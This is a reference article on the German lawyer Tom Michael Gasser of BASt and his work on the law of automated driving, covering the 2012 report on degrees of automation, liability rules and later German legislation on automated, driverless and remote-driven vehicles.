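# Tom Michael Gasser: career and main works on the law of automated driving

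## Gasser's career at the German road research institute

Tom Michael Gasser is a German lawyer who works on driver assistance and automated driving at the Bundesanstalt für Straßen- und Verkehrswesen (BASt), the road research institute of Germany's transport ministry. He led the BASt project group that in 2012 defined partial, high and full automation of vehicles and assessed all three under German law. In 2014 he published a chapter on the legal questions of autonomous vehicles. Later he and several colleagues developed a scheme for classifying driving functions, from simple warnings to continuous automation. Most of the evidence for his career comes from title pages, imprints and catalogue entries, which establish dates and tasks fairly well but show very little about the ranks he held.

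### The institute and its name

BASt was founded in 1951 and has been based in Bergisch Gladbach, near Cologne, since 1983. According to its annual report, the *Jahresbericht 2024*, the institute had 413 employees, 209 of them scientists, and a budget of 51 million euros. Much of its work concerns bridges, tunnels and road surfaces, and another large part concerns vehicles and driver behaviour. BASt gives the transport ministry scientific grounds for its decisions, through both research projects lasting several years and quick answers to day-to-day questions. Its staff also help to draft technical rules and standards, in Germany and internationally. BASt does not make law, so its reports on what German traffic law permits are expert advice, and courts and parliament are free to disagree.

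The Bundesanstalt für Straßenwesen (BASt, roughly "federal institute for roads") changed its name on 1 February 2025. It added *Verkehr* (transport) because its research had long covered more than roads, but kept the abbreviation BASt. Its English name changed from the Federal Highway Research Institute to the Federal Highway and Transport Research Institute. The ministry's name also changed, from the Ministry for Digital and Transport in the 2024 annual report to the Ministry of Transport in BASt's *Jahresbericht 2025*. Both names of the institute appear on Gasser's publications, and the change helps to date one of them.

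### A lawyer in the vehicle technology department

BASt has a legal office in its central administration, alongside personnel and organisation. However, the institute's online archive files Gasser's publications under the vehicle technology department. These include BASt's 2012 report, *Rechtsfolgen zunehmender Fahrzeugautomatisierung*, and Gasser's later chapters and conference paper. The 2012 report belongs to a series on automotive engineering, but its subject class is law.

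The vehicle technology department also deals with crash protection, emissions, driver assistance and connected vehicles. One of its sections is called Automated Driving. Its members who wrote for the 2024 and 2025 annual reports are a physicist and several psychologists, so a lawyer there would not be the only person without an engineering degree.

The closest thing to a published reason for having a lawyer in the department is a comment by Andre Seeck, then its head and now vice-president of BASt. *Automatisiertes Fahren* (2018) responded to interviews and press reports that followed the Verkehrsgerichtstag, an annual German conference on traffic law, and that in Seeck's view had muddled the technical basics. Seeck wanted people to be clear about which level of automation they meant, what the existing rules already covered and, above all, whether they were arguing about rules of conduct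 or technical requirements. Seeck wrote that lawmakers depend on objective and comprehensive advice from researchers. A department could hardly give such advice on conduct law without someone trained in it.

Since 2021, authorities have been able to approve cars that keep their lane by themselves in slow motorway traffic, at up to 60 km/h, under a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping. When such a system reaches its limits, the person in the driver's seat has ten seconds to take over. Engineers can test all of this on a track, but national traffic law determines whether that person may watch a film while the car drives itself. BASt accordingly notes that people can use these cars as intended in countries such as Germany, where national law allows it. Where it does not, a driver would break the law by using the car as intended, even if it had passed every technical test.

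Engineering research at BASt also draws on the law. Two BASt researchers, Bryan Bourauel and Maximilian Grabowski, have proposed testing whether automated vehicles drive defensively. They took the requirement from the first section of the StVO, the German road traffic regulations, which requires everyone on the road to show caution and consideration. To make this duty measurable, they drew up scenarios from accident data and typical traffic conflicts, then staged some of them on a finished but unopened stretch of motorway and in a disused barracks. A vehicle passes if it reacts early to signs that a situation is about to become critical. The work comes partly from the Automated Driving section and, like Gasser's own, considers legal duties and technical functions together, though he is not an author of it.

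### Training and posts

Gasser holds the title *Assessor juris* (Ass. jur.), which German lawyers may use after completing a period of practical training and passing the second of two state examinations. The second examination qualifies them to become judges or practise as attorneys. The title pages and catalogue entries of Gasser's main publications do not list a university, an examination year or a job title at BASt.

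In the abstract of *Fundamental and special legal questions for autonomous vehicles*, Gasser bases the chapter's legal views on "nine years of experience" in research on driver assistance systems. Gasser wrote the chapter in August 2014, which puts Gasser's entry into the field at about 2005. The abstract does not state that all nine years were at BASt, although nothing points to another employer.

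Gasser's first documented post was leader of the project group on the legal consequences of vehicle automation. The title page of the German report, Gasser, Arzt and colleagues' *Rechtsfolgen zunehmender Fahrzeugautomatisierung*, lists Gasser first among fifteen people, with the note *Projektgruppenleitung*. The title page of the English translation of part 1, Gasser, Arzt and colleagues' *Legal consequences of an increase in vehicle automation*, gives this as "Leader of the Project Group". BASt put the German report online on 9 August 2012. The title pages don't show how long the group had been working by then or who appointed Gasser to lead it.

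Gasser's next documented task at the institute was supervising other people's research. In December 2019 BASt published *Infrastrukturbedarf automatisierten Fahrens*, a basic study of the road infrastructure that automated driving needs. The imprint lists Gasser under *Fachbetreuung*, meaning that he oversaw the project's subject matter. The project number ends in 2014, so this work may have begun well before the report came out.

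By 2024 Gasser was coordinating another working group, with Alexander Frey, who had co-authored an earlier paper on classification. Its task was to identify what research was still needed on teleoperation, in which a person outside the vehicle either drives it by remote control or sends it information that helps it to carry on. German law has allowed a form of the second kind since 2021, under which a "technical supervisor" may assist a vehicle that otherwise drives itself. Three of the group's members, Frank Flemisch, Tobias Hesse and Markus Maurer, had also served in the project group of 2012.

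Sources differ on Gasser's role in the teleoperation report. The title page of the July 2024 version, Baumann, Bengler and colleagues' *Technical report of the working group "Research Needs in Teleoperation"* (2024), lists Gasser and Frey as coordinators. Frey is also in the alphabetical list of authors, but Gasser is not. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) has its own record of the report, Gasser, Frey and colleagues' *Technical report of the working group "Research Needs in Teleoperation"* (2024), which lists Gasser first of 33 authors. The title page is better evidence because it comes from the group itself, so "coordinator" is the safer description.

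The same report is the latest dated evidence of Gasser's position. BASt later published it in its own series, in German as *Forschungsbedarf Teleoperation* and in English as *Research Needs in Teleoperation*. Both editions list Gasser and Frey as coordinators and assign the project to the Automated Driving section. Both carry the institute's new name, so BASt cannot have printed them before February 2025. A 2026 handbook chapter is more recent, but its catalogue entry lists no affiliation for Gasser. Gasser's co-author on that chapter, the psychologist Elisabeth Shi, left BASt in February 2026, so their joint authorship doesn't show where Gasser works now.

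Documents name Gasser as a member of two bodies, the project group of 2012 and the teleoperation group. BASt as an institution is involved far more widely. In its 2024 report it counted 928 committees in which it took part. It also contributes to United Nations vehicle regulations and works with Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars for consumers. Gasser has co-written a chapter that covers Euro NCAP and contributed a paper to an international safety conference, but neither these publications nor BASt's wider work show that he personally belonged to any other body.

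### Main publications

Two of the chapters below are listed in BASt's archive under 2018 and 2019, but those are the dates of the archive entries, and the books are older.

- 2012: *Rechtsfolgen zunehmender Fahrzeugautomatisierung*, the project group's final report, with fourteen co-authors, among them Clemens Arzt, Frank Flemisch, Tobias Hesse and Markus Maurer.
- 2014 (date of writing): *Fundamental and special legal questions for autonomous vehicles*, a chapter by Gasser alone for a project of the Daimler and Benz Foundation.
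- No later than 2018: Gasser, Seeck and Smith's *Framework conditions for the development of driver assistance systems*, a handbook chapter with Andre Seeck and the American legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith on German law, US law and Euro NCAP.
- 2017: Gasser, Frey and colleagues' *Comprehensive definitions for automated driving and ADAS* (2017), a conference paper with Alexander Frey, Andre Seeck and Rico Auerswald of the Fraunhofer Institute for Transportation and Infrastructure Systems.
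- 2020: Shi, Gasser and colleagues' *The Principles of Operation Framework* (2020), a journal article with Elisabeth Shi as first author, Andre Seeck and Rico Auerswald.
- 2024: *Technical report of the working group "Research Needs in Teleoperation"*, which Gasser coordinated with Alexander Frey.
- 2026: Shi and Gasser's *Classification of Automated Driving Functions* (2026), a chapter with Elisabeth Shi in the *Handbook Assisted and Automated Driving*.

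Gasser is the sole author of only the 2014 chapter and expressly marks the legal views in it as personal. The other works are joint, often written with engineers or psychologists, so a particular sentence in them may not be Gasser's own.

### Driver, keeper and manufacturer

Gasser repeatedly discusses three roles in his legal writing. The driver controls the vehicle on the road, and the manufacturer builds it and puts it on the market. The keeper (*Halter*), a term with no exact counterpart in everyday English, uses a vehicle for their own account, bears its costs and decides on its use. The keeper is often the owner, but someone who leases a car for several years can be its keeper while the leasing company owns it. The keeper of a family car is usually also its driver, whereas the keeper of a company car is normally the firm and an employee drives it.

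German law deals with these roles in two different ways. Rules of conduct, most of them in the StVO, govern how people must behave in traffic. A driver who breaks them may be fined even if nobody is hurt, for instance for running a red light on an empty road at night. Liability law applies only once there is damage, and determines who has to pay for it.

The liability of driver and keeper is based on the Road Traffic Act (StVG). The keeper is liable even without fault, on the theory that whoever puts a dangerous machine on the road should answer for the harm it causes. The driver is liable only for fault, but the law reverses the usual burden of proof, so the driver has to show that he or she was not careless. Manufacturers are liable under separate product liability rules, which require a defect in the product. A defect can be hard for an outsider to prove, so a great deal depends on who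 bears the burden of proof.

Suppose an employee reads e-mails while a company car steers itself, and the car hits a cyclist. Conduct law determines whether the employee was allowed to read, regardless of whether the cyclist was harmed. The firm is liable as keeper in any case, and in practice its compulsory insurer pays. The employee is also liable unless they can prove they were not at fault. If a defect in the steering system caused the crash, the manufacturer may have to pay as well.

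The two bodies of law are separate, but a change in one can create problems in the other. If lawmakers permit drivers to read e-mails while the system drives, doing so is no longer careless in itself, and a rule that presumes the driver's fault becomes harder to justify. The keeper's liability does not have this problem because it never depended on anyone's attention.

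## The 2012 report on degrees of automation and German law

The project group that Gasser led wanted to establish how German law would apply to a car that drives itself for part of a journey. As far as its members knew, nobody had assessed this before. They regarded legal uncertainty as a major obstacle to putting such cars on the market. They expected only to collect the points on which the law mattered and the questions that other sciences still had to answer, not to remove the uncertainty.

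### How the group worked

Arne Bartels of Volkswagen, a team of lawyers around Clemens Arzt at the Berlin School of Economics and Law, and the attorney Wolfgang Vogt each wrote one part of the final report. The other members contributed in writing and at four in-person meetings. The table of definitions is dated 6 September 2010, so the group had defined its terms more than a year before the report appeared. In the acknowledgements of the German edition from BASt, Gasser writes that differences of opinion marked the discussions and always enriched them. The English translation has only "slight differences in opinion".

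Part 1 gives the group's shared view. The other three parts express only their authors' opinions: Bartels wrote part 2 on technology, the Arzt team part 3 on conduct and registration law, and Vogt part 4 on liability. BASt translated only part 1, and the English version by Gasser and colleagues went online on 19 December 2013. Gasser signed the acknowledgements, but none of the four parts is Gasser's own work.

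The technical part came first because the legality of automation depends on what the driver still has to do and how much warning the car gives. Bartels therefore described three imaginary systems: a Motorway Assistant (partial automation), a Motorway Chauffeur (high automation) and a Motorway Pilot (full automation). All three work on the same roads and in the same speed range, so any difference in the legal result must come from the degree of automation. Bartels left open details that had no legal weight, such as the exact top speed, but specified others very precisely. For instance, the Assistant follows the German ban on overtaking on the right, including the exception for queues moving at 60 km/h or less, which a car may pass on the right at up to 20 km/h faster.

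Gasser and colleagues acknowledged a limitation of this method. Real products would combine several degrees of automation to be safe enough, so strictly speaking, the findings apply only to the imaginary systems. Bartels also left out a feature that engineers were already discussing, the ability of less automated cars to stop themselves in some situations. In the report, only the Pilot can do this, because the group wanted sharp boundaries.

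### The five categories

The group classified driving by how the driver and the system divide the work. The higher categories differ in whether the driver must monitor constantly and whether the system can always reach a minimal risk condition by itself. This condition is a comparatively safe state, usually a standstill in a suitable place.

| Category | Who steers, accelerates and brakes | Must the driver monitor permanently? | Can the system always reach a minimal risk condition alone? |
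|---|---|---|---|
| Driver only | The driver | Yes | No system is active |
| Assisted | The driver does one task (steering or speed control), the system the other, within limits | Yes | No |
| Partial automation | The system, for a time or in specific situations | Yes | No |
| High automation | The system, for a time in specific situations | No, but the driver must take over when prompted, after sufficient lead time | No |
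| Full automation | The system, within a defined application | No | Yes |

Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, is an example of assisted driving. Partial automation adds steering, which is a large technical step. Because the driver has to watch the road in both cases, the legal step is much smaller, and the group doubted whether assistance deserved a special legal position at all.

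High automation is the awkward category because the driver may look away but is still the only fallback. A highly automated system detects all its own limits but cannot bring the car to safety from every situation. If the driver ignores the prompt to take over, Bartels's Chauffeur switches off after a while, as the Assistant does. The group left it to behavioural research to determine how long a "sufficient" lead time would have to be.

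### Why the driver had to keep watching

Gasser and colleagues derived the duty to watch the road at all times from several provisions, because no single sentence of the StVO states it. Section 3 allows drivers to go only as fast as they can while keeping control of the vehicle. Section 1 imposes a general duty of caution, and further sections regulate distance and overtaking. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic also contains the idea of control. All these rules address a human who takes part in traffic.

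None of the three systems prevents drivers from meeting these duties, because drivers can override each at any time. The legal question is therefore whether a driver who uses a system as intended still meets those duties.

With partial automation, the driver has to stay attentive and intervene at once if the car follows the one in front too closely or goes faster than the driver feels able to handle. Anyone who uses cruise control today already has to do this, and the group found no conflict between partial automation and the StVO.

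High and full automation are worth the technical effort only if the driver may stop watching. In German law, the group argued, an action requires conduct controlled by a person's will. An omission can also count, as when a driver watches the system and decides not to intervene. But a driver who looks away for a legally relevant time does not know what is happening on the road and cannot form a will about that specific situation. There is then neither an act nor a relevant omission, and the human control that the StVO presupposes is missing. The group pointed to court rulings on gross negligence as a guide to how long is too long, one about a driver distracted by a piece of chewing gum that had fallen to the floor of the car and another about a driver who turned round at 120 km/h.

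Even if the machine obeys every traffic rule, that doesn't help, because the StVO binds people. Its rules would bind a machine only if lawmakers turned them into technical requirements. The group found the result rather odd for full automation, since the car can stop safely whether or not anyone responds. The law therefore required much more of the driver than was needed for safety. With high automation, safety still depends on somebody taking over.

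The argument shows convincingly that the StVO did not provide for an absent-minded driver, but it is less clear about what such a driver does wrong. If there is no relevant omission while the driver looks away, the breach must lie in looking away in the first place. The Arzt team states more directly, in the abstract of its part of the BASt volume, that drivers have a duty to observe traffic constantly and that, if they breach it, they are liable for failing to override the system, including under criminal law.

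### Hands off the wheel, and drivers who lose consciousness

The StVO expressly forbids riding a bicycle or motorcycle with no hands. Because lawmakers had clearly limited this ban to single-track vehicles, the group concluded that it could not be extended to cars. Lawyers nevertheless regard hands-free driving in an ordinary car as a breach of the duty of caution, because a gust of wind or a bump may require immediate steering.

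A partially automated car corrects for wind and bumps itself, but the driver may still have to react to an obstacle that the system cannot handle. Whether the driver can let go of the wheel therefore depends on traffic. This may be possible on a wide, clear and nearly empty motorway, but the driver has to hold the wheel in a narrow lane at roadworks or in dense, fast traffic. The group could not say whether people driving hands-free react to a sudden obstacle as safely as those already holding the wheel, and it asked psychologists to find out.

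The group also examined an emergency stop system, which takes over only when the driver can no longer act, such as after a stroke or an epileptic fit. It brakes gently to a stop with the hazard lights on, pulls onto the hard shoulder if it can, unlocks the doors and calls for help. Technically this resembles full automation, but it does not conflict with the StVO, since a rule of conduct cannot oblige an unconscious person to watch the road. However, people who have reason to expect such an attack must not drive.

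The group expected the manufacturer of an emergency stop system to match the state of the art when the system goes on sale. It rejected, as a standard, the idea that anything is better than an unconscious driver in an uncontrolled car. Because the driver in an emergency stop has not chosen to give up control, the group did accept limits that would be unacceptable in the Chauffeur or the Pilot. For example, the system might leave its lane where markings are missing, provided that nobody can yet build a better one.

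### Who pays, and who has to prove what

Under section 7 of the StVG, keepers are liable without fault for both driving errors and technical defects. An automated steering system is part of the vehicle, so Gasser and colleagues saw no need for a new rule.

The presumption in section 18 that the driver is at fault suits partial automation, where a driver who fails to correct the system has breached a duty. Under high or full automation, the group reasoned, the driver can be at fault only by overriding the system or ignoring a prompt to take over. If the presumption remained, drivers would have to prove that the system was active when the crash happened, which they may be unable to do. The group found this tolerable because the vehicle's compulsory insurance also covers the driver. The report's summary is firmer, calling the burden of proof no longer appropriate. In both places, the group assumed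 that the StVO would first permit drivers to look away.

In manufacturer's liability, a product is defective if it lacks the safety the public may legitimately expect. Manufacturers must allow for foreseeable misuse, in which users accidentally exceed limits that are not obvious to them, but are not responsible for abuse, in which users deliberately ignore limits they ought to know. In part 4 of the BASt volume, Vogt gives the example of a stool that breaks when somebody stands on it, a use its maker should have expected. Driving fast through fog and relying on the cruise control to detect what the driver cannot see is abuse, provided the manual clearly warns against it.

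Partial automation makes this line hard to draw. The system may steer correctly for an hour, so a driver who stops watching notices no ill effect until it is too late. Where no technical safeguard was available, the group wanted manufacturers to present such cars so clearly that even an average driver would take it for granted that the system must be monitored. Above all, manufacturers were to avoid confusion with higher degrees of automation. Vogt adds that a warning in the manual does not cancel a promise in an advertisement. A washing machine manual may tell owners to turn off the water when they go out, but the warning is of little use if the advertisement shows a woman starting the machine and leaving to play tennis.

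Highly and fully automated systems must cope with every situation that can arise while they drive. The group therefore inferred that damage occurring in that phase suggests a product defect, unless another road user alone caused it, the driver overrode the system, or the driver failed to take over after sufficient lead time. This inference does not formally reverse the burden of proof. As Vogt explains, an injured person who sues under the Product Liability Act must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them.

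### One collision under three degrees of automation

Suppose a motorway lane ends at a one-day roadworks site. An automated car fails to merge properly and hits a car travelling correctly in the next lane, injuring the other driver. Suppose also, as the group did, that the StVO allows drivers to look away under high and full automation.

The keeper of the automated car is liable in all three versions. The injured driver has to show that the harm arose from the operation of that car, but not whether a person or a computer was steering. Only force majeure would release the keeper, by which Vogt means an extraordinary, unavoidable event from outside, such as an earthquake. A failure of the car's own equipment never qualifies. The injured driver can claim directly from the keeper's insurer.

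With partial automation, the Assistant does not detect the roadworks in time and the driver has to intervene. If the driver was reading, the presumption of fault is justified. To escape liability, drivers have to prove that they were not careless, for instance because somebody else caused the crash. The injured person can also sue the manufacturer but would have to prove a defect, perhaps using advertising that exaggerated what the system could do.

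Under high automation the Chauffeur detects the roadworks and prompts the driver to take over. If the prompt comes early enough and the driver carries on reading, the driver is at fault and the inference against the manufacturer fails. If no prompt comes, the driver has done nothing wrong but has to prove that the system was driving. The missing prompt then points to a product defect, because a highly automated system by definition detects all its limits.

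The Pilot should handle the roadworks alone, without any prompt. The driver has to prove that the Pilot was active and that the driver did not override it. If the driver proves this, a collision with a car that was following the rules strongly suggests a defect, although the injured person formally has to prove the defect.

Vogt's own analysis differs from the group's. Vogt describes the Chauffeur as fully automatic, has no section on the Pilot, and holds that a driver who ignores the prompt is also at fault for driving too fast or too close. Vogt concludes that automation makes essentially no difference to road traffic liability. That is right for keepers, but the group's view is more convincing for drivers, because a driver who is legally allowed to look away can hardly be careless for failing to check the speed.

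### What the group expected of the technology

Gasser and colleagues included a sketch of how automation might affect accidents. One area stands for accidents that automation cannot prevent, another for those it can, and a small third area for new accidents that it causes. The group assumed that the prevented accidents would outnumber the new ones many times over, but called its considerations theoretical. The sketch contains no data and is best read as a statement of the group's optimism. The group started from the observation that human error causes most accidents, but this does not show how many of them a machine would avoid, particularly if drivers turn out to be poor at taking back control.

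The members worried that a few accidents caused by automation could block a technology that would save lives overall. They suggested looking at the debate over compulsory seat belts for arguments that might apply. They also asked for research on keeping drivers alert and on road infrastructure such as clear lane markings, continuous hard shoulders and wildlife fences.

They thought partial automation was already feasible in simple situations, but full automation for public roads was not in sight. They cited a presentation that forecast complete automation no earlier than 2050. Even the Assistant faced an obstacle outside the StVO, because a United Nations regulation on steering equipment required automatic steering to switch off just above 10 km/h. Drivers could lawfully use such a system on a motorway, but it could not yet get approval for motorway speeds.

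### The law of 2017 and the first approved systems

In 2017 parliament changed the part of the law that had ruled out high and full automation. The new sections 1a and 1b of the StVG allow drivers to turn away from traffic and from the controls while such a system drives. According to the federal government's evaluation for parliament, *Bericht über die Ergebnisse der Evaluation der Regelungen zum automatisierten Fahren* (2021), the aim was legal certainty for consumers and industry. Drivers who look away while using an ordinary assistance system may still be acting negligently.

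Under Section 1a, the system must be able to obey the traffic rules that apply to drivers. The project group had said that this kind of technical requirement would be needed to bind a machine. Drivers must be able to override the system at any time, and it must prompt them to take over with sufficient lead time. The function must also be covered by international technical regulations that apply in Germany or by an exemption under European approval law.

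Section 1b is stricter towards drivers than the group's 2012 definition of high automation. Under that definition, drivers could wait for the prompt to take over and did not have to recognise for themselves that they were needed. Under section 1b, they must remain ready to perceive what is going on, and must take over without culpable delay when prompted or when obvious circumstances show that the system can no longer be used as intended. How absorbed a driver can become in a film and still notice such circumstances depends on the individual case. The presumption of fault in section 18 also still applies, so it matters who can prove whether the driver or the system was driving. United Nations working groups have therefore considered a memory that records which of them was in control.

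Drivers could not use their new freedom for several years. United Nations Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping in slow motorway traffic, came into force only on 22 January 2021. In April 2021 the German government reported that Germany had not yet approved any car with such a function and that it knew of no applications. Japan had already approved a Honda with a traffic jam system. Germany had proposed extending the regulation to lane changes and to speeds of up to 130 km/h, and the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations later adopted both changes.

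Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority gave Mercedes-Benz the first approval under Regulation 157 in December 2021, and three years later it approved a version for up to 95 km/h. These systems do not fit neatly into the 2012 categories. They are highly automated in that the driver must take over when prompted, but the regulation also requires the car to stop by itself if the driver does not respond, which the imaginary Chauffeur could not do. The group had expected real products to mix the degrees in this way, and had also noted that higher automation is easier at low speed because the car can soon come to a standstill. In 2026, drivers in Germany may look away from the road only if they are using an approved system and remain ready to take over. A separate Act of 2021 covers vehicles without a driver.

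## The chapter on legal questions of autonomous vehicles

Two years after the 2012 report, Gasser wrote about cars that would need no driver. He did so for the Daimler und Benz Foundation's Villa Ladenburg project, which dealt with technology that its participants expected only in the distant future. The results appeared as a book, *Autonomous Driving* (2016), edited by Maurer, Gerdes and colleagues. Markus Maurer had also been part of the 2012 group.

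Gasser thought that applying existing law, as the 2012 group had done, would be of limited use for machines that act on their own in public. He therefore turned to the basic rights in the constitution, which he expected to outlast changes in technology. He offered the result as a personal contribution to the debate on whether society would accept such vehicles.

### The driver's authority over the system

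The project worked with four imaginary vehicles. The Interstate Pilot drives itself on motorways while the driver becomes a passenger, and Autonomous Valet Parking parks the car after its user has got out. The third drives itself on approved roads and needs a driver only on the others. Vehicle on Demand has no driver's seat and could carry unaccompanied children. Gasser saw no need for a new law on this, because parents already have a duty to supervise their children and would have to judge whether a particular child was mature enough to travel alone.

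In August 2014, drivers could already buy partially automated cars. In such a car, the driver and the system do the same job in parallel, and the driver's input takes priority if the two conflict. In the manual for its adaptive cruise control, Daimler therefore told drivers that they remained responsible for distance, speed and timely braking. An autonomous vehicle decides independently, but Gasser called the decisions of a partially automated system derivative, because they remain in effect only while a driver with authority over the system watches and accepts them.

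Someone reading while the Interstate Pilot drives can still override it, but has not followed the traffic and so has no basis for a better decision. Gasser concluded that the power to override at any time, which had dominated earlier debates about the Vienna Convention, loses its meaning in such vehicles. Passengers need only be able to make the vehicle stop at the nearest safe place, because a vehicle they could not stop would restrict their personal freedom.

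Gasser went too far in applying this even to an occupant who happens to be paying attention, because a person who sees a child run into the road has a good basis for braking. The 2017 amendment took a middle course that does not fit the distinction, because it lets drivers look away but requires them to react to obvious circumstances.

### People outside the car

The 2021 Act on Autonomous Driving added sections 1d to 1l to the StVG. It allows driverless vehicles in operating areas that the authorities have approved. According to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026) by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, parliament's research service, such a vehicle must drive without constant monitoring. Its occupants must be able to deactivate it at any time, and it then brings itself to a minimal risk condition. This closely resembles the right to stop that Gasser had described, although it may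 well have another origin.

A technical supervisor outside the vehicle can deactivate it or approve a manoeuvre when it is stuck. The vehicle must check that manoeuvre and must not carry it out if it would endanger people. In an assisted car, by contrast, the human can always overrule the machine. The supervisor is liable under general tort law for negligent supervision, without the presumption of fault that applies to drivers. At present only a natural person can be a supervisor. The digital industry association Bitkom, in *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), wants the law to allow companies and other legal persons as well.

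Remote driving is different because a person outside the car steers it. The transport ministry has allowed this since 1 December 2025 under the *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (2025), published in the federal law gazette (Bundesgesetzblatt). Remote operators count as drivers under the StVG while they steer or have to steer. In Gasser's terms, the driver's authority has merely moved to another place. The operator must be at least 21, have held a licence for three years, work for the keeper and drive only one vehicle at a time.

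The operator can do little with that authority if the picture arrives late, so the ordinance sets a normal limit of 0.2 seconds for the combined delay of the picture and the steering command. If the delay is longer, the operator has to slow down until the car travels no further during it than it would have travelled in 0.2 seconds at its original speed. The permitted speed is therefore the original speed multiplied by 0.2 and divided by the actual delay in seconds. At 50 km/h a car covers 2.78 metres in 0.2 seconds, so a delay of 0.25 seconds reduces the permitted speed to 40 km/h.

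heise online, in *Remote-controlled cars allowed to drive on public roads*, reported that a Berlin car-sharing company would use the new rules to deliver cars to customers' doors. The rules expire at the end of November 2030. Until then keepers must have the effects studied independently and send the reports to BASt, among others. The text of the ordinance gives no indication of whether the teleoperation group that Gasser coordinated had any part in it.

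### Why parliament should decide

Article 2 of the German constitution protects life and physical integrity, and also obliges the state to protect people from one another. Yet Gasser noted that road traffic in Germany killed 3,339 people and injured 374,142 in 2013. Motor vehicles covered 724 billion kilometres that year, or 217 million kilometres for each death. Most people accept this danger because they need mobility. One can argue that motorists consent to a danger they help create, but this argument does not apply to pedestrians and cyclists, who accounted for 911 of the deaths.

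Autonomous vehicles would add a new danger, the automation risk, because even good systems sometimes fail. German constitutional law requires parliament, rather than the ministries, to decide matters that are essential to basic rights. Gasser thought that permitting the automation risk was probably such a matter.

Gasser had two doubts about this. First, if cars became autonomous in small steps, the last step might no longer seem essential. Second, the Federal Constitutional Court had been undemanding in the past. In a case about breeder reactors, it was satisfied with the general intention parliament had expressed in the Atomic Energy Act, and the StVG is constitutional even though it does not spell out the risks traffic poses to life. Still, he seriously doubted that the StVG of 2014 could cover machines that make their own decisions.

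Parliament did decide, in 2017 and again in 2021, so no court had to settle the point. The federal government's bill for the 2021 Act, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*, opens with a practical reason, the wish to move driverless vehicles from trials to regular operation. The outcome agrees with Gasser's view but is weak evidence that lawmakers shared his reasoning. For remote driving the ministry used only an ordinance, which is easier to defend on his argument because a human still drives.

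Gasser considered it realistic that lawmakers would require automated vehicles to be at least as safe as existing cars. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) set a stricter standard, considering approval justifiable only if automated driving promised less harm than human driving. The transport minister had appointed the fourteen-member commission, which was led by the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio.

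Gasser was neither a member of the Ethics Commission nor one of the experts who addressed it. Markus Maurer did address it. The commission did not cite Gasser's chapter, but it cited three others from the German edition of the same book, including one by Armin Grunwald, who sat on the commission.

### Faults in the car and dangers on the road

The 2012 group had inferred that damage during full automation suggests a product defect. Gasser became more cautious in the chapter, reasoning that if every wrong control decision were a defect, the manufacturer would be liable alongside the keeper in almost every crash. That might be fair if wrong control decisions caused all accidents, but he suspected that the traffic system itself causes some of them.

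Nearly everyone may use the roads for nearly any purpose, and cars pass pedestrians at speeds that society regards as normal. At such speeds, a car may be unable to stop in time if a pedestrian suddenly steps off the kerb. Speed is then a cause of the accident, but it is also part of how traffic works. The StVG already provides for "unavoidable events" when damage is divided among the owners of several vehicles, and the test is whether an ideal driver, not a superhuman one, could have avoided the event. Gasser accepted that better technology would make some of these events avoidable.

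Gasser's point is a good objection to inferring a defect from every crash. It is weaker as a defence for manufacturers, because they determine how fast their cars pass a pedestrian. If a slower car would have stopped in time, driving at normal speed was a control decision. Gasser had no figures on how many accidents the traffic system causes and asked for research. The Ethics Commission later took a fairly similar position, assigning responsibility to those who decide on infrastructure, policy and law as well as to manufacturers and operators.

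Manufacturers can also escape liability if nobody could have recognised the defect when the product went on sale. Gasser expected this defence to have almost no practical importance. It fails if any scientist or engineer in the world could have recognised the defect and the manufacturer had access to that knowledge.

Like the 2012 group, he expected few problems with the keeper's liability, since even a driverless vehicle can have a keeper. Parliament kept this liability in 2021 and, as the Wissenschaftliche Dienste explain, added duties such as regular maintenance and a daily check before departure. It also doubled the maximum compensation for personal injury caused by automated driving to 10 million euros.

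Victims can still claim from the keeper's insurer, but the difficult question is whether the insurer can recover the money from the manufacturer. In the Heidelberg dissertation *Die Haftung für Unfälle mit autonomen Fahrzeugen*, Diestel asks whether existing liability law can fairly balance the competing interests. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste regard dividing the costs between insurers and manufacturers as the largest open problem, along with fitting German law to the new European rules on AI. Citing a 2025 article by Wern and Lenzen, they report that insurers' claims against manufacturers often fail because software defects are hard to prove and insurers have little access to the system's data. They also cite Stöber, Möller and Willmer (2024), who expect costs to shift increasingly to manufacturers. That seems likely only if defects become easier to prove.

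A European directive of 2024 expressly treats software as a product and helps claimants where technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. Such relief would have part of the effect of the 2012 inference. Manufacturers could then respond with Gasser's objection by showing that the car drove properly and that the situation on the road caused the crash. Germany has had few occasions to test any of this. On 27 April 2026 the Federal Motor Transport Authority told the research service that no vehicle in the country had an operating permit for this degree of automation.

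### Recording who was driving

After a collision, courts today can ask both drivers what happened, but passengers who were reading or asleep can seldom help. Gasser therefore thought that autonomous cars would need to record data if courts were to go on dividing damage according to each side's share in causing it. He also expected some drivers to claim falsely that the system had been in control, to avoid a fine or shift the blame to the manufacturer.

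He considered recording compatible with data protection if the data stayed in the vehicle, users knew about it and it was stored permanently only after an accident. Recording could also be limited to periods of automated control. But the moments when control passes between driver and system matter most, and recording them inevitably captures data about the driver. The Ethics Commission likewise wanted a record of who is responsible at any time, especially during handovers.

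Since 2017, section 63a of the StVG has required cars to store their position, the time and duration of automated driving and any prompts to take over. These data help to show who was driving, but are much less useful for explaining why the system made a mistake. Section 1g requires data from driverless vehicles too. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste, it is unclear how far insurers may use them, and the duty to collect them is in tension with European data protection law. The ordinance on remote driving is clearer because it requires keepers to give the stored data to third parties who need them for claims after an accident. Keeping data in the car, as Gasser wishes, protects users well, but an insurer trying to prove a software defect would need the data outside the car.

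### Dilemma situations

In a "dilemma situation", a car cannot avoid harming one of two people. Gasser expected such cases to be exceedingly rare, if they occurred at all. A car that slows down early enough will usually avoid them, and where harm is unavoidable, the traffic system may be the cause. The problem arises only because computers can do more than human drivers, who need time to react and whose shock the law takes into account. A computer may still be able to brake or steer around a pedestrian when a driver could not, and in most emergencies this would simply save someone.

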